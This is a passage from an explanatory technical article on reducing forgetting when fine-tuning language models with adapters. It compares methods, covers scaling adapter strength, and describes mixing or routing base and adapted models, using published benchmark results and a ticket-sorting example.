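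Orthogonal fine-tuning did best on Qwen, but its lead depends on the block size. The next table gives the changes in points, then the percentage scores on two of the three general tests. The base model scored 26.4% on Natural Questions and 45.3% on instruction following.

| Adapter | Trainable weights (millions) | Mathematics | General | Natural Questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
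| Orthogonal, blocks of 16 | 8.5 | +7.0 | −4.4 | 18.2 | 41.3 |
| Orthogonal, blocks of 32 | 17.6 | +11.6 | −2.6 | 24.7 | 41.1 |
| Orthogonal, blocks of 64 | 35.7 | +10.9 | −11.0 | 2.8 | 39.0 |
| Orthogonal, blocks of 128 | 71.9 | +12.5 | −10.0 | 7.8 | 37.5 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | 10.1 | +7.0 | −5.3 | 19.4 | 38.1 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | +7.2 | −7.8 | 16.7 | 34.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40.4 | +9.6 | −12.1 | 3.8 | 34.4 |
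| LoRA, rank 32 | 80.7 | +10.1 | −8.8 | 13.8 | 35.0 |

With blocks of 64, orthogonal fine-tuning forgot roughly as much as LoRA of similar size. Most of the variation comes from Natural Questions, where scores range from 2.8% to 24.7% with no steady pattern. Orthogonal fine-tuning's advantage on instruction following is smaller but more consistent, at 2.5 to 6.6 points for adapters of similar size. It probably forgets less than LoRA on this task, but by less than in the headline comparison.

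Protection was much weaker on Llama. Orthogonal fine-tuning and KeepLoRA each lost about 12 points of general ability, and KeepLoRA also lost almost half of the base model's mathematics score. VeRA kept the most general ability and still gained a point in mathematics. Scores for this model are noisy. The paper's detailed results list the unchanged Llama model twice, with general averages of 53.0 and 56.8, so a four-point gap between two methods could be noise.

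PiSSA's losses were by far the worst, and on Llama its mathematics score fell to 0.7%. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 2e-4 for every adapter, which may be part of the cause. Both of PiSSA's matrices start with large values, so a step of a given size changes their product more than in LoRA, where B starts at zero. Luo, Kuang and colleagues used a rate ten times lower, and in their experiment PiSSA kept slightly more world knowledge than LoRA (19.2% against 18.3%) and scored ten points higher in mathematics.

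Fifty thousand examples is more than 1,500 times the company's 32 tickets. None of these methods has few-shot results here, so their ranking may be different with so few examples.

### Do distorted representations cause forgetting?

To explain the differences, Huang and colleagues ran the general tests through the base and adapted models and compared the internal activations, which are the vectors that a layer produces. They used two main measures, both of which ignore a rotation that all the activations share:

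- The Procrustes residual finds the single rotation that best lines up the adapted activations with the original ones, then measures the remaining mismatch relative to their original size. It is 0 if the activations have only rotated.
- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar the examples are to one another before and after training. It is 1 if that pattern is unchanged.

Across 20 supervised checkpoints, each measured at eight places in the model, forgetting had a correlation of 0.71 with the Procrustes residual and −0.76 with CKA, so models whose activations were more distorted tended to forget more. The distance the activations moved predicted forgetting less well. In a related measurement, orthogonal fine-tuning changed one layer's outputs on general text about six times as much as LoRA did, yet caused less forgetting.

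The table shows averages for each method at one place in the middle of the model.

| | Orthogonal | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | MiLoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes residual | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.164 | 0.164 | 0.438 |
| CKA | 0.934 | 0.856 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.440 |
| General ability lost (points) | 7.8 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 16.4 | 34.6 |

Most of the pattern comes from the two extremes, orthogonal fine-tuning and PiSSA. Among the three methods between them, LoRA distorted activations the most but caused the least forgetting, although the differences are small.

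Huang and colleagues present the measures as diagnostics, not as a causal theory. The activations come from the same general tests that define forgetting, so the same damage could cause both distortion and lower scores. A learning rate too high for a method would produce both. The 160 measurements also come from only 20 trained models, so they aren't independent. A shared rotation can change the model's answers even when both measures show no distortion, because the later layers' frozen weights don't rotate to match.

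Testing whether the distortion causes the loss of general ability would require undoing the distortion in a trained model, leaving the rest of the adapter unchanged, and checking whether general scores recover. Shuttleworth and colleagues ran a similar test by shrinking intruder dimensions.

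## Does turning the adapter down after training recover general ability?

Turning the adapter down usually recovers some general ability, and in a few experiments it recovered nearly all of it with little or no loss on the target task. The developer trains the adapter as usual, then adds only part of the update to the frozen weights:

W = W₀ + λ · (α/r) B A

The adapter strength λ (lambda) runs from 0, which gives the base model, to 1, which gives the adapted model. Fleshman and Van Durme call scaling the adapter in this way partial adaptation. They argue that at full strength the adapter counts as much as the original weights, although it has usually learned from far less data. This can cause overfitting on the new task and worse results elsewhere.

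λ multiplies the product BA. A developer who halves both thin matrices therefore gets a quarter of the update, not half. Setting a smaller α before training isn't equivalent either, because training can compensate by making B larger.

### Three inputs at four strengths

The rank-one ticket sorter from earlier shows what λ does. At full strength, its adapter added 10 points to the "technical" score on a typical technical ticket, 3 on a contract and 5 on the chargeback ticket. On the chargeback ticket, the base model scored "billing" 3 points above "technical". The table assumes that the adapter's additions shrink in proportion to λ.

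| λ | Technical ticket: chance the reply is "technical" | Contract: chance the reply starts with "technical" | Chargeback ticket: lead of "billing" over "technical" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 9.0% | −2 |
| 0.75 | 92.4% | 4.5% | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 2.2% | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | 7.6% | 1.0% | +1.75 |

Below a strength of 0.6, the base model's knowledge of card payments again determines the label for the chargeback ticket. But at 0.5, the model answers an ordinary technical ticket with just a label only half the time, and otherwise starts a sentence with "This". The company can avoid that problem by comparing the model's scores for the two labels instead of letting it write freely.

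### Why a weaker adapter can be better at its own task

Picture each possible set of weights as a point. The base model is one point and the best weights for the target task are another, at a squared distance of 1. Training aims at the best point, but with few examples it misses in a random direction. Say the average squared miss, called the variance, is 0.5. Applying a fraction λ of the update leaves the model short of the best point by 1 − λ of the distance, and it shrinks the random miss to λ times its size. The expected error is

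(1 − λ)² + 0.5 λ²

The expected squared error is 1 for the base model, 0.5 for the adapted model, and lowest at λ = 2/3, where it is 0.33. For a squared distance D and a variance V, the best strength is D/(D + V), which is below 1 whenever the training data contains noise.

With fewer examples, the variance is larger and the best strength is lower. In the next table, D stays at 1, and the variance is assumed to be 0.5 with 64 examples and to double each time the number of examples halves.

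| Examples | Variance (error at λ = 1) | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

The base model's error is 1 in every row. When trained on 16 examples, the adapter at full strength has twice the base model's error, but it still helps at a third of its strength.

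The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the miss is pure chance. That assumption holds if a phone signature happens to appear in all the technical tickets of one small sample, but not if the signature comes from how the company collects its tickets, which would bias every sample in the same direction. Lowering λ weakens such a shortcut only as much as it weakens everything else the adapter learned, so any correction has to come from the base model.

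### Averaging a model with its starting point

A weighted average of the base and trained models' weights gives the same result as scaling the update by λ. Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested such averaging on three models of 7 to 9 billion weights, each trained for one pass through Dolly, a set of about 15,000 instructions with answers. The main runs appear to have updated every weight, since the paper treats LoRA as a separate extension.

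The models were scored on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10. Two penalties were also tried during training, one on the size of the weights and one on their distance from the base model's weights.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on size | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Penalty on size, then averaged with base | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
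| Penalty on distance | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
| Penalty on distance, then averaged with base | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised all six scores, by 0.07 to 0.29, although Dolly teaches the skill that MT-Bench measures. Hao and colleagues call the underlying problem overadaptation, meaning that the model adapts so much to the new data that it gets worse even at the target task. When they repeated one averaged Llama run with five random seeds, the standard deviation was 0.06, so the Llama gains are close to noise and the Qwen and Gemma gains are more convincing.

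Averaging also improved the target-task score of a rank-32 LoRA adapter on Llama-3-8B, from 5.83 to 5.99. General ability hardly changed in this run. Accuracy went from 73.71% to 73.87% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and from 65.29% to 65.31% on MMLU. For the fully fine-tuned Llama models, Hao and colleagues plot MT-Bench against the same two general tests, and the averaged models combine high MT-Bench scores with general accuracy better than unaveraged ones, especially at strengths above 0.5.

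### What the linear theory adds

Hao and colleagues explain their results using linear regression with far more weights than examples. The pretrained model fits an old task well. Fine-tuning then finds the nearest weights that fit every noisy example of a new task exactly. The error on the new task again has a term from the difference between the tasks, which falls as λ rises, and a term from noise in the examples, which grows with λ². The first term shrinks only in directions that the training examples cover. In other directions, the model keeps the base model's error at any λ.

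Under the assumptions of one proof, there is a threshold below 1 such that every adapter strength between it and 1 does better than the fine-tuned model on the new task. If performance is instead measured by the errors on the old and new tasks, weighted equally, the threshold is half as high.

In the worked example, suppose general text depends on the same directions as the tickets, and the base model makes no errors on it. The full update has an expected squared length of 1 + 0.5, so the general error at strength λ is 1.5λ². At λ = 1/3, the target error is 0.5, the same as at full strength, but the general error is 0.17 instead of 1.5, a ninth as much.

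The theory's guarantee for the target task covers only training with no penalty or with a penalty weaker than the ideal value. That value is the noise variance divided by the product of the number of examples and the size of the task difference. Averaging thus compensates for a penalty that was too weak. A developer who could find the ideal penalty would have less to gain from averaging, but it is hard to find with a few dozen tickets, and testing strengths after training takes much less compute than retraining with many penalties.

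### Scaling back on mathematics

Huang and colleagues traced the path between the base and adapted models for their mathematics and medical adapters. They found that the final checkpoint often overshoots, and that an earlier point on the path keeps most of the target gain and more of the model's general ability.

Their most detailed figures are for orthogonal fine-tuning, which rotates a layer's input and so has no update to multiply. They instead multiply Q, the matrix that defines the rotation, by √λ, because their measure of rotation strength grows with the square of Q. At λ = 0.4, this reduces an 11-degree rotation to about 7 degrees. The table shows percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B after mathematics training.

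| λ | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 35.3 | 47.0 |
| 0.1 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
| 0.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 |
| 0.5 | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| 0.7 | 47.4 | 45.3 |
| 0.9 | 45.0 | 44.3 |
| 1 | 46.9 | 44.4 |

With the adapter at half strength, the model regained all the general ability it had lost, and its mathematics score fell by 0.3 points. In a separate comparison, a strength of 0.4 raised mathematics from 46.93% to 48.10% and general ability from 44.37% to 47.53%. The general gain fits the table well, but the mathematics gain is probably luck, since the mathematics scores at 0.3 and 0.5 were both below the full adapter's. After medical training, a strength of 0.4 raised the general score from 42.4% to 48.2% and left the medical score almost unchanged.

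Huang and colleagues also tried scaling the change in the weights directly, as one would with LoRA, and found it worse for these rotations. That comparison is hard to trust because the mathematics score stayed between 43.9% and 44.6% from λ = 0.1 to λ = 0.9, although it must approach the base model's 35.3% as λ approaches 0.

For LoRA, the paper gives exact figures only after reinforcement learning, where the target score was the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries. After 500 training steps, reducing the adapter's strength to 0.3 raised the target score from 73.8% to 75.3% and the general score from 43.3% to 48.1%. After 200 steps, reducing it to 0.7 raised the general score from 44.6% to 47.3%. But elsewhere the paper reports a general score of 48.3% for the same 200-step adapter at full strength, so this smaller gain could come from differences between test runs. Huang and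 colleagues also report results for the best strength they tried, which makes the method look better.

### Why stopping early isn't the same

Huang and colleagues compared checkpoints saved during training with the final adapter at different strengths, plotting target score against general score for each. The two curves bent in opposite directions, and no saved checkpoint matched the best combinations of scores that scaling reached. They conclude that late overfitting can't fully explain why the final adapter moved too far.

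A likely reason is that a model learns some things sooner than others. In the mT5 experiment described earlier, the model learned the form of the answer first and the task afterwards. Suppose an adapter learns only to "reply with a bare label" in the first half of training and only to "tell billing from technical" in the second. Stopping halfway keeps all of the label habit, which damages other work, and none of the sorting skill. Scaling the final update by a half keeps half of each. This explanation is an inference, and real training doesn't divide so neatly.

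The comparison may also be unfair to early stopping. The learning rate in these runs fell gradually towards the end, so a checkpoint saved midway came from a period of larger, noisier steps. A shorter run with its own falling learning rate might do better. A developer could also use both methods, stopping when the held-out loss starts to rise and then scaling down the adapter.

### A separate strength for each layer

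A single λ shrinks every layer's update by the same factor, but training changes some layers more than others. In the orthogonal adapter for mathematics, later layers had much larger updates than early ones. Huang and colleagues therefore tried two rules that need no search. MinScale shrinks every layer's update to the strength of the weakest one, while SafeScale uses the average of the first five layers as its reference.

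| Adapter, after mathematics training | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal, full strength | 46.9 | 44.4 |
| Orthogonal, SafeScale | 47.2 | 46.7 |
| Orthogonal, MinScale | 47.8 | 46.9 |
| LoRA rank 8, full strength | 42.5 | 39.2 |
| LoRA rank 8, SafeScale | 43.9 | 39.6 |
| LoRA rank 8, MinScale | 44.9 | 43.1 |

MinScale recovered about half of the general ability that the LoRA adapter had lost and raised the mathematics score by 2.5 points. For the orthogonal adapter, MinScale did about as well as a uniform strength of 0.4.

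Rules like these suit few-shot training because they use no validation data, though none of these studies tested them on small datasets. One weakness of MinScale is that it would shrink the whole adapter to almost nothing if a single layer barely changed during a short run.

### Adding an adapter to an instruction-tuned model

Many developers release both a pretrained model and a version trained further to follow instructions. Fleshman and Van Durme's method, RE-Adapt, treats the difference between the two as an adapter. They train a second adapter on new documents, starting from the pretrained model, and then add both adapters to that model at half strength each.

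The second adapter had rank 64 and was trained for ten passes through English news articles from 2020. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the exact reference answer, for questions about the news and for Natural Questions, a set of questions that the articles don't cover.

| Version | Llama-3, news | Llama-3, general | Gemma, news | Gemma, general | Mistral, news | Mistral, general |
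|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 19 | 34 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Instruction-tuned, then adapter at full strength | 22 | 22 | 18 | 12 | 21 | 13 |
| RE-Adapt | 27 | 34 | 18 | 17 | 22 | 23 |

RE-Adapt avoided the drop of 12 points on Llama-3 and 9 on Mistral, and it answered the news questions at least as well. It differs from the ordinary adapter in both its starting model and its strength, so the table can't show how much λ contributed. In a simpler test that changed only the strength, with no new training, turning down Llama-3's instruction tuning improved its answers to Natural Questions. This suggests that instruction tuning also masks some of what pretraining taught. All of these tests are question answering, so they don't show whether the half-strength models still follow complicated instructions.

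Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, keep the instruction tuning at full strength and scale only the new knowledge. They train a rank-16 LoRA adapter on the pretrained-only model, using the new documents and some generated questions and answers, then add the adapter to the instruction-tuned model, multiplied by λ. They don't train it on the instruction-tuned model because continued pretraining on plain text tends to damage instruction following. During training, they replace the pretrained-only model's token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token) with those of the instruction-tuned model, so that the adapter learns with the embeddings it will later be used with.

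The next table shows the percentage of questions Mistral-7B answered correctly, for one technical manual and for ten long articles. In the columns marked "retrieval failed", the prompt included passages that software had looked up, but not the right one. Chat Vector, an earlier method, also trains on the pretrained-only model but doesn't tune the strength or swap the embeddings.

| Method | Manual, question only | Manual, retrieval failed | Articles, question only | Articles, retrieval failed |
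|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model | 53.7 | 54.2 | 17.6 | 14.7 |
| Chat Vector | 71.5 | 78.7 | 11.7 | 16.1 |
| DKL | 73.8 | 79.3 | 25.8 | 21.8 |

On the manual, DKL's lead over Chat Vector is no bigger than the standard error of about 2.5 points. On the articles, when given only the question, Chat Vector did worse than the untrained model, while DKL did better. Either of DKL's two changes could explain this difference.

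For DKL, Bhushan and colleagues train until the training loss levels off instead of stopping early, and rely on λ to control overfitting. The ticket company could copy this only if its model's developer released the pretrained-only version. The DKL tests also cover only recalling documents, not learning to label from a few examples.

### Choosing λ with a few dozen tickets

After a single training run, an adapter can be tested at any strength without retraining. But results on a small validation set are noisy, which makes it hard to choose the best strength. Hao and colleagues chose among nine strengths using 600 validation examples, and Bhushan and colleagues say that the best settings are highly sensitive to the data and that there is no principled way to find them.

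The error calculation suggests that a rough choice of strength can still help, because every strength between (D − V)/(D + V) and 1 beats the adapted model on the target task. With a variance of 0.5, that means any strength between a third and 1. Testing four values, such as the 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 that Bhushan and colleagues tried, is probably enough, since differences between finer steps would mostly be noise. Without validation data, 0.5 is a reasonable default. Fleshman and Van Durme found that it worked across their models and datasets, though their adapters were trained on far more than a few dozen examples.

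Average loss on held-out tickets is a better guide than accuracy for choosing λ, because loss changes smoothly with λ while accuracy changes in steps of one ticket. The training tickets are no use for this because the adapter has memorised their labels, so full strength will nearly always look best on them.

Choosing the strength on tickets alone also tends to give too high a value, because ticket loss doesn't measure damage to other work. The drift check on old contracts and emails, suggested earlier for choosing β, works for λ too. Since lowering λ normally reduces drift, the company can use the lowest λ whose loss on held-out tickets is close to the best.

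## Can the original and adapted models answer together?

The original and adapted models can answer together if the software runs each input with the adapter off and again with it on, then combines the results to choose each token. The base model then contributes to every answer, whereas a KL penalty uses it only in training, and turning down a merged adapter produces a single compromise model. In published tests, combining the models usually recovered much of the lost general ability and often beat the adapted model on the task it was trained on. None of those tests used an adapter trained on a few dozen examples.

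### Mixing the scores for one token

Suppose the company's prompt asks for one of the two labels, so only two tokens matter. For one ticket, the models give these scores, also called logits:

| | Score of "billing" | Score of "technical" | Probability of "billing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| Adapted model | 0 | 1 | 27% |
| Average of the scores | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |

"Billing" has the higher average score because the base model scores it 2 points above "technical", while the adapted model scores "technical" only 1 point above "billing". Averaging the probabilities instead of the scores gives "billing" 57%.

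The two averages can differ much more than this. In the earlier example with a doubled update, the chance that the reply about a contract started with "technical" was 0.5% under the base model and 66.5% under the adapted model. Averaging the probabilities gives 33.5%, while averaging the scores gives 9.0%. Score averaging keeps a token unlikely when either model scores it very low, but probability averaging gives every token at least half of the higher of its two probabilities.

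In that simple example, averaging the scores gives the same result as setting the adapter's strength to 0.5, because the adapter's effect adds directly to the scores. In a real model the results differ, because the separate pass with the adapter off lets the later frozen layers retrieve facts without disruption from the adapter. Having both sets of scores also lets the software vary the mix from token to token.

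### IMSM: a trained gate

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Interweaving Memories of a Siamese Large Language Model*, trained a small network to choose the mix. Their method, IMSM, combines the models' final hidden states, the vectors that each pass produces just before the model computes its token scores. For each new token, it calculates

g = sigmoid([q_base, h_base, h_adapted, q_adapted] · W_A · W_B)

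h = g · h_base + (1 − g) · h_adapted

h_base and h_adapted are the two hidden states at the current token, and q_base and q_adapted are each model's final hidden state averaged over the user's question. The square brackets join the four vectors end to end. W_A and W_B are thin trainable matrices, and the sigmoid function maps each result to a number between 0 and 1. The gate g has one number for each entry of the hidden state, and the second formula multiplies entry by entry. The model's usual output matrix then turns h into token scores.

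If every entry of g were the same, this would mix the scores in that proportion. In the two-token example, a gate of 0.9 would give "billing" 85% and a gate of 0.2 would give it 40%.

Training adjusts the adapter, W_A and W_B together, using the ordinary next-token loss on the target task, while everything else stays frozen. With an inner width of 8 and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the gate has 163,840 weights, about 4% as many as the LoRA adapter in the same experiment.

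The main experiments used ChatGLM3-6B, Qwen1.5-4B and Llama3-8B. The four target tasks were judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, judging whether a sentence is grammatical, answering questions about a passage, and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows results with rank-16 LoRA after three epochs. The grammar scores are correlations with the correct answers, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and the other scores are percentages correct.

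| Model | Method | Paraphrase | Grammar | Reading | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3 | Base model | 74.72 | 43.99 | 58.47 | 45.79 |
| | LoRA | 86.67 | 63.56 | 74.38 | 44.50 |
| | LoRA with IMSM | 87.13 | 65.21 | 79.15 | 48.45 |
| Qwen1.5 | Base model | 74.20 | 46.50 | 56.58 | 18.35 |
| | LoRA | 86.41 | 65.23 | 63.63 | 50.27 |
| | LoRA with IMSM | 87.25 | 65.80 | 65.64 | 52.69 |
| Llama3 | Base model | 68.17 | 37.96 | 49.23 | 3.23 |
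| | LoRA | 89.10 | 71.65 | 87.26 | 59.59 |
| | LoRA with IMSM | 89.04 | 72.05 | 87.85 | 61.26 |

IMSM beat LoRA in 11 of the 12 comparisons, usually by three points or less. The most interesting result is ChatGLM3 on mathematics, where LoRA alone scored below the base model but IMSM's combination of the two beat both. With roughly 1,300 test problems, the standard error of each score is about 1.4 points, so LoRA's apparent loss to the base model could be chance. IMSM's gain of almost four points over LoRA is less likely to be chance.

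Song and colleagues measured forgetting by training on one task and testing on others. WebQ and FreebaseQA test factual knowledge, MultiRC tests understanding of short passages, and the last column repeats the paraphrase test. The Qwen and Llama runs used DoRA, a LoRA variant that trains the size and direction of the weights separately.

| Model and training | Method | WebQ | FreebaseQA | MultiRC | Paraphrase |
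|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3, reading | Base model | 25.5 | 36.8 | 71.7 | 74.7 |
| | LoRA | 20.5 | 38.6 | 66.7 | 70.3 |
| | LoRA with IMSM | 21.1 | 38.0 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| Qwen1.5, mathematics | Base model | 32.3 | 47.1 | 67.0 | 74.2 |
| | DoRA | 27.5 | 41.2 | 66.0 | 73.9 |
| | DoRA with IMSM | 28.9 | 43.5 | 68.3 | 74.3 |
| Llama3.1, mathematics | Base model | 41.8 | 76.4 | 54.2 | 42.4 |
| | DoRA | 32.8 | 65.9 | 58.7 | 55.6 |
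| | DoRA with IMSM | 40.3 | 75.5 | 66.9 | 47.9 |

On Llama3.1, IMSM recovered most of the nine or ten points lost on each test of factual knowledge. On Qwen it recovered only 30 to 40% of the losses on those tests, and on ChatGLM3 it recovered about half of the average loss across the four tests. All four tests require short answers, so these results are weak evidence about contract summaries.

### What can a gate learn from tickets alone?

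The training loss covers only the target task, so it doesn't train the gate to use the base model on other inputs, such as a contract, and the gate has to extrapolate there. IMSM may protect general ability simply because it mixes in some of the base model for every input.

Song and colleagues' comparisons partly support this. They tested one version that added the two hidden states in equal parts and another whose gate lacked the question averages. After LoRA training on the reading task, these simpler versions averaged 51.6% and 52.0% on the four other tests, compared with 50.6% for the full gate and 49.0% for LoRA alone. The full gate did best with two other kinds of adapter, though with one of them it led by less than a tenth of a point. It helped more clearly on the reading task itself, where LoRA scored 74.4%, equal mixing 76.5% and the full gate 79.2%.

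An adapter that has memorised a few dozen training tickets is nearly always right about them but less reliable on new ones, so a gate trained on the same tickets would learn to favour the adapter too much. With 32 tickets, the gate would also have more than 5,000 weights of its own per ticket. The company could train the adapter on half of the tickets and the gate on the rest, but then each would have only 16. Song and colleagues ran no few-shot tests, and the standard training sets for their four tasks have roughly 3,700 to 11,000 examples.

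### Fixed mixtures

A fixed mixture has no gate to train, which makes it easier to use with little data. In *CPR for LLMs*, Ki, Nam and colleagues (2026) used a half-and-half average of the original and fine-tuned models' probabilities as a baseline for their own method. They fully fine-tuned Gemma3-4B and Llama3.1-8B on about 8,000 school mathematics problems, so the "fine-tuned" rows below don't come from adapters.

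They also tested RouteLLM, a public program that sends each whole request to either a weaker or a stronger model. The perfect-routing row is calculated from the other scores, assuming that every mathematics problem goes to the fine-tuned model and everything else to the base model. The general score averages three multiple-choice tests of knowledge, common sense and science.

| Method | Gemma, mathematics | Gemma, general | Llama, mathematics | Llama, general |
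|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.8 | 59.2 | 38.3 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned model | 53.3 | 52.5 | 54.9 | 48.9 |
| Half-and-half average | 55.8 | 58.3 | 59.4 | 56.4 |
| RouteLLM | 52.7 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 49.3 |
| Perfect routing of requests | 53.3 | 59.2 | 54.9 | 63.4 |
| CPR | 56.1 | 61.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |

The average of the original and fine-tuned models beat the fine-tuned model alone on mathematics by 2.5 to 4.5 points. It also recovered most of the lost general ability on Gemma and about half on Llama. In a repeat of the experiment with medical questions, the average again beat the fine-tuned model on both the subject it was trained on and general ability.

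Mixing models in fixed proportions works badly when one of them is weak at the task. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) merged the scores of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the pretrained-only model, one tuned on instructions, and one trained further to suit people's preferences. The merged scores did worse than the best single version on 16 of 18 tests, and worse than all three on eight. On school mathematics, the merged version scored 38.3%, compared with 56.8% for the best single version. If a ticket company trains its adapter on a chat model, the original model is more useful in the mix than a pretrained-only model would be, since pretrained-only models often fail to follow instructions.

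### Choosing a model for each token

CPR, Ki and colleagues' method, uses the fine-tuned model only for tokens that seem to need it. Its router learns from the target-task answers, one token at a time. It learns to use the base model when that model's top choice is correct, and the fine-tuned model when only the fine-tuned model is right. Training skips tokens that both models get wrong. The router consists of two small networks that read the base model's final hidden states. One summarises the question, and the other chooses which model to use for each token.

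As the model writes an answer, CPR averages the router's estimate for the current token with its estimates for earlier tokens, giving recent ones more weight. If the average is below 0.35, CPR uses only the base model, and if it is above 0.65, only the fine-tuned model. In between, it mixes the two models' probabilities, using the average as the fine-tuned model's weight.

Like IMSM's gate, this router trains only on target-task data, and Ki and colleagues measured how often it calls the specialist model on other tasks. On Gemma, it called the mathematics model for 34.0% of tokens in mathematics problems and 21.6% in general tests. On Llama, the figures were 39.9% and 29.5%. The router had partly learned when the specialist was useful, but still called the specialist for more than a fifth of the tokens in unrelated questions. After medical training, Gemma's router called the medical model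 more often on general knowledge questions (22.6%) than on the kind of medical question it was trained on (14.8%).

How well CPR protects general knowledge also depends on the task. Training Gemma on questions about financial reports lowered its general knowledge score from 54.2% to 25.3%. CPR brought the score back only to 46.9%, and lost 10 of the 32 points that training had gained on finance.

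In the smallest run, which used 1,000 mathematics problems, the base model scored 29.1% on new problems, the fine-tuned model 36.3% and CPR 39.7%. CPR's general knowledge score was slightly above the base model's. Ki and colleagues warn that CPR may do worse when data is scarce. They also retrained RouteLLM and another router on their 8,000 examples. Both did worse than the public versions, which they attribute to too little data.

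Ticket labels would be especially poor training material for the router because a one-word label provides only one or two decisions, while a mathematics solution provides dozens. If the prompt doesn't ask for a bare label, the base model starts every reply with the wrong token, so all 32 tickets would teach the router to use the adapter.

A rule that needs no training avoids this. *Speculate, then Collaborate* (Wang, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) has one model draft the answer and replaces a token only if the other model ranks a different token first, the drafting model gives its own choice a probability below 0.5, and the other model's choice has more than half that probability. One of the paper's tests paired the Mistral 7B base model, as the drafter, with a version fine-tuned on mathematics.

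| Test | Base model | Mathematics model | Average of probabilities | Confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 61.5 | 46.6 | 56.6 | 62.4 |
| School mathematics | 25.0 | 35.4 | 36.6 | 45.5 |
| Programming | 27.4 | 9.8 | 18.9 | 25.6 |

The rule recovered nearly all the lost ability, and averaging recovered roughly half to two thirds. The first two tests are shortened versions with about 100 questions each, so the ten-point gain on mathematics is uncertain.

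They also trained a decision tree to make the same choice from the two probabilities alone, using three general instruction examples. It did better than averaging on every test except mathematics. The tree has far less to learn than IMSM's gate, though each example supplied many training tokens.

For the chargeback ticket, the rule would keep the base model's "billing", which has a probability of about 95%. It would also keep the wrong label for a crash on the payment page if the base model gave "technical" a high probability. Stating the company's labelling rule in the prompt would help, as it would with a strong KL penalty.

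### Switching the adapter on for whole requests

The company could also turn the adapter on only for tickets, as suggested earlier. In Ki and colleagues' experiment, perfect routing would have kept all of the base model's general ability but added nothing on the target task. Its average score across mathematics and general ability would have been higher than the half-and-half mixture's on Llama (59.1 versus 57.9) and lower on Gemma (56.3 versus 57.1).

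Real routing can be much worse than that. RouteLLM's scores suggest that it sent nearly everything to the fine-tuned mathematics model. This is unsurprising, because it was trained on people's preferences between chatbots, and this experiment needed it to recognise mathematics. A wrong choice can hurt performance. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) tested adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medicine on one another's subjects, and the mismatched ones often did worse than the base model.

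Several recent methods choose among many adapters. In *Adaptive Minds* (2025), the base model reads the request and a description of each adapter, then picks one. *LoRAWeaver* (2026) runs the request through the frozen model, calculates how each adapter would respond to the hidden representations, and compares that response with a stored example of the adapter's usual response. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2025) picks the adapter whose A matrix responds most strongly to each token's representation at each layer, without training data or a trained router.

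The ticket company needs the option of using no adapter, which these methods mostly don't address. Fleshman and Van Durme's formula always applies the adapter with the highest score, so with one adapter it would always apply that one. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) tests a pool with no adapter for the task at hand, but the router there has to use adapters for other tasks. The company could set a minimum score and use no adapter for text that scores below it. Even if it has few labelled tickets, it has plenty of old contracts and emails for checking whether they score below the minimum.

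Routing requests doesn't fix the errors on tickets, so the company could use the base model alone for contracts and average the two models' label scores for tickets.

### Showing the base model the adapted model's answer

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* runs the two models in sequence instead of mixing their scores. The fine-tuned model answers first. The base model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. The method needs no training beyond the original fine-tuning.

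Across 19 pairs of models, having the original and adapted models answer together kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the lost general ability. In three of the pairs, the adapted model had learned to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English, and its failures resemble those of a ticket-sorting model that replies "billing" to everything.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Base model shown the fine-tuned answer |
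|---|---|---|---|
| Average error on English meals (lower is better) | 35.3 | 16.4 | 18.4 |
| Recognises input that isn't about food (%) | 98.8 | 22.6 | 98.0 |
| Answers in the user's language (%) | 77.3 | 1.9 | 73.7 |

When the base model received its own first answer instead, its error on English meals stayed at 36.6, so the gain doesn't come just from a second attempt.

For the ticket sorter, the base model could overrule "technical" on the chargeback ticket because it has general knowledge about chargebacks. But the instruction to accept the suggestion unless it is clearly wrong could make the base model keep an overfitted label. If the adapter is often wrong on new tickets, a more neutral instruction might work better. Testing on a few held-out tickets would show whether the base model corrects more labels than it spoils. The method hasn't been tested in a few-shot setting either.

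### What the second pass costs

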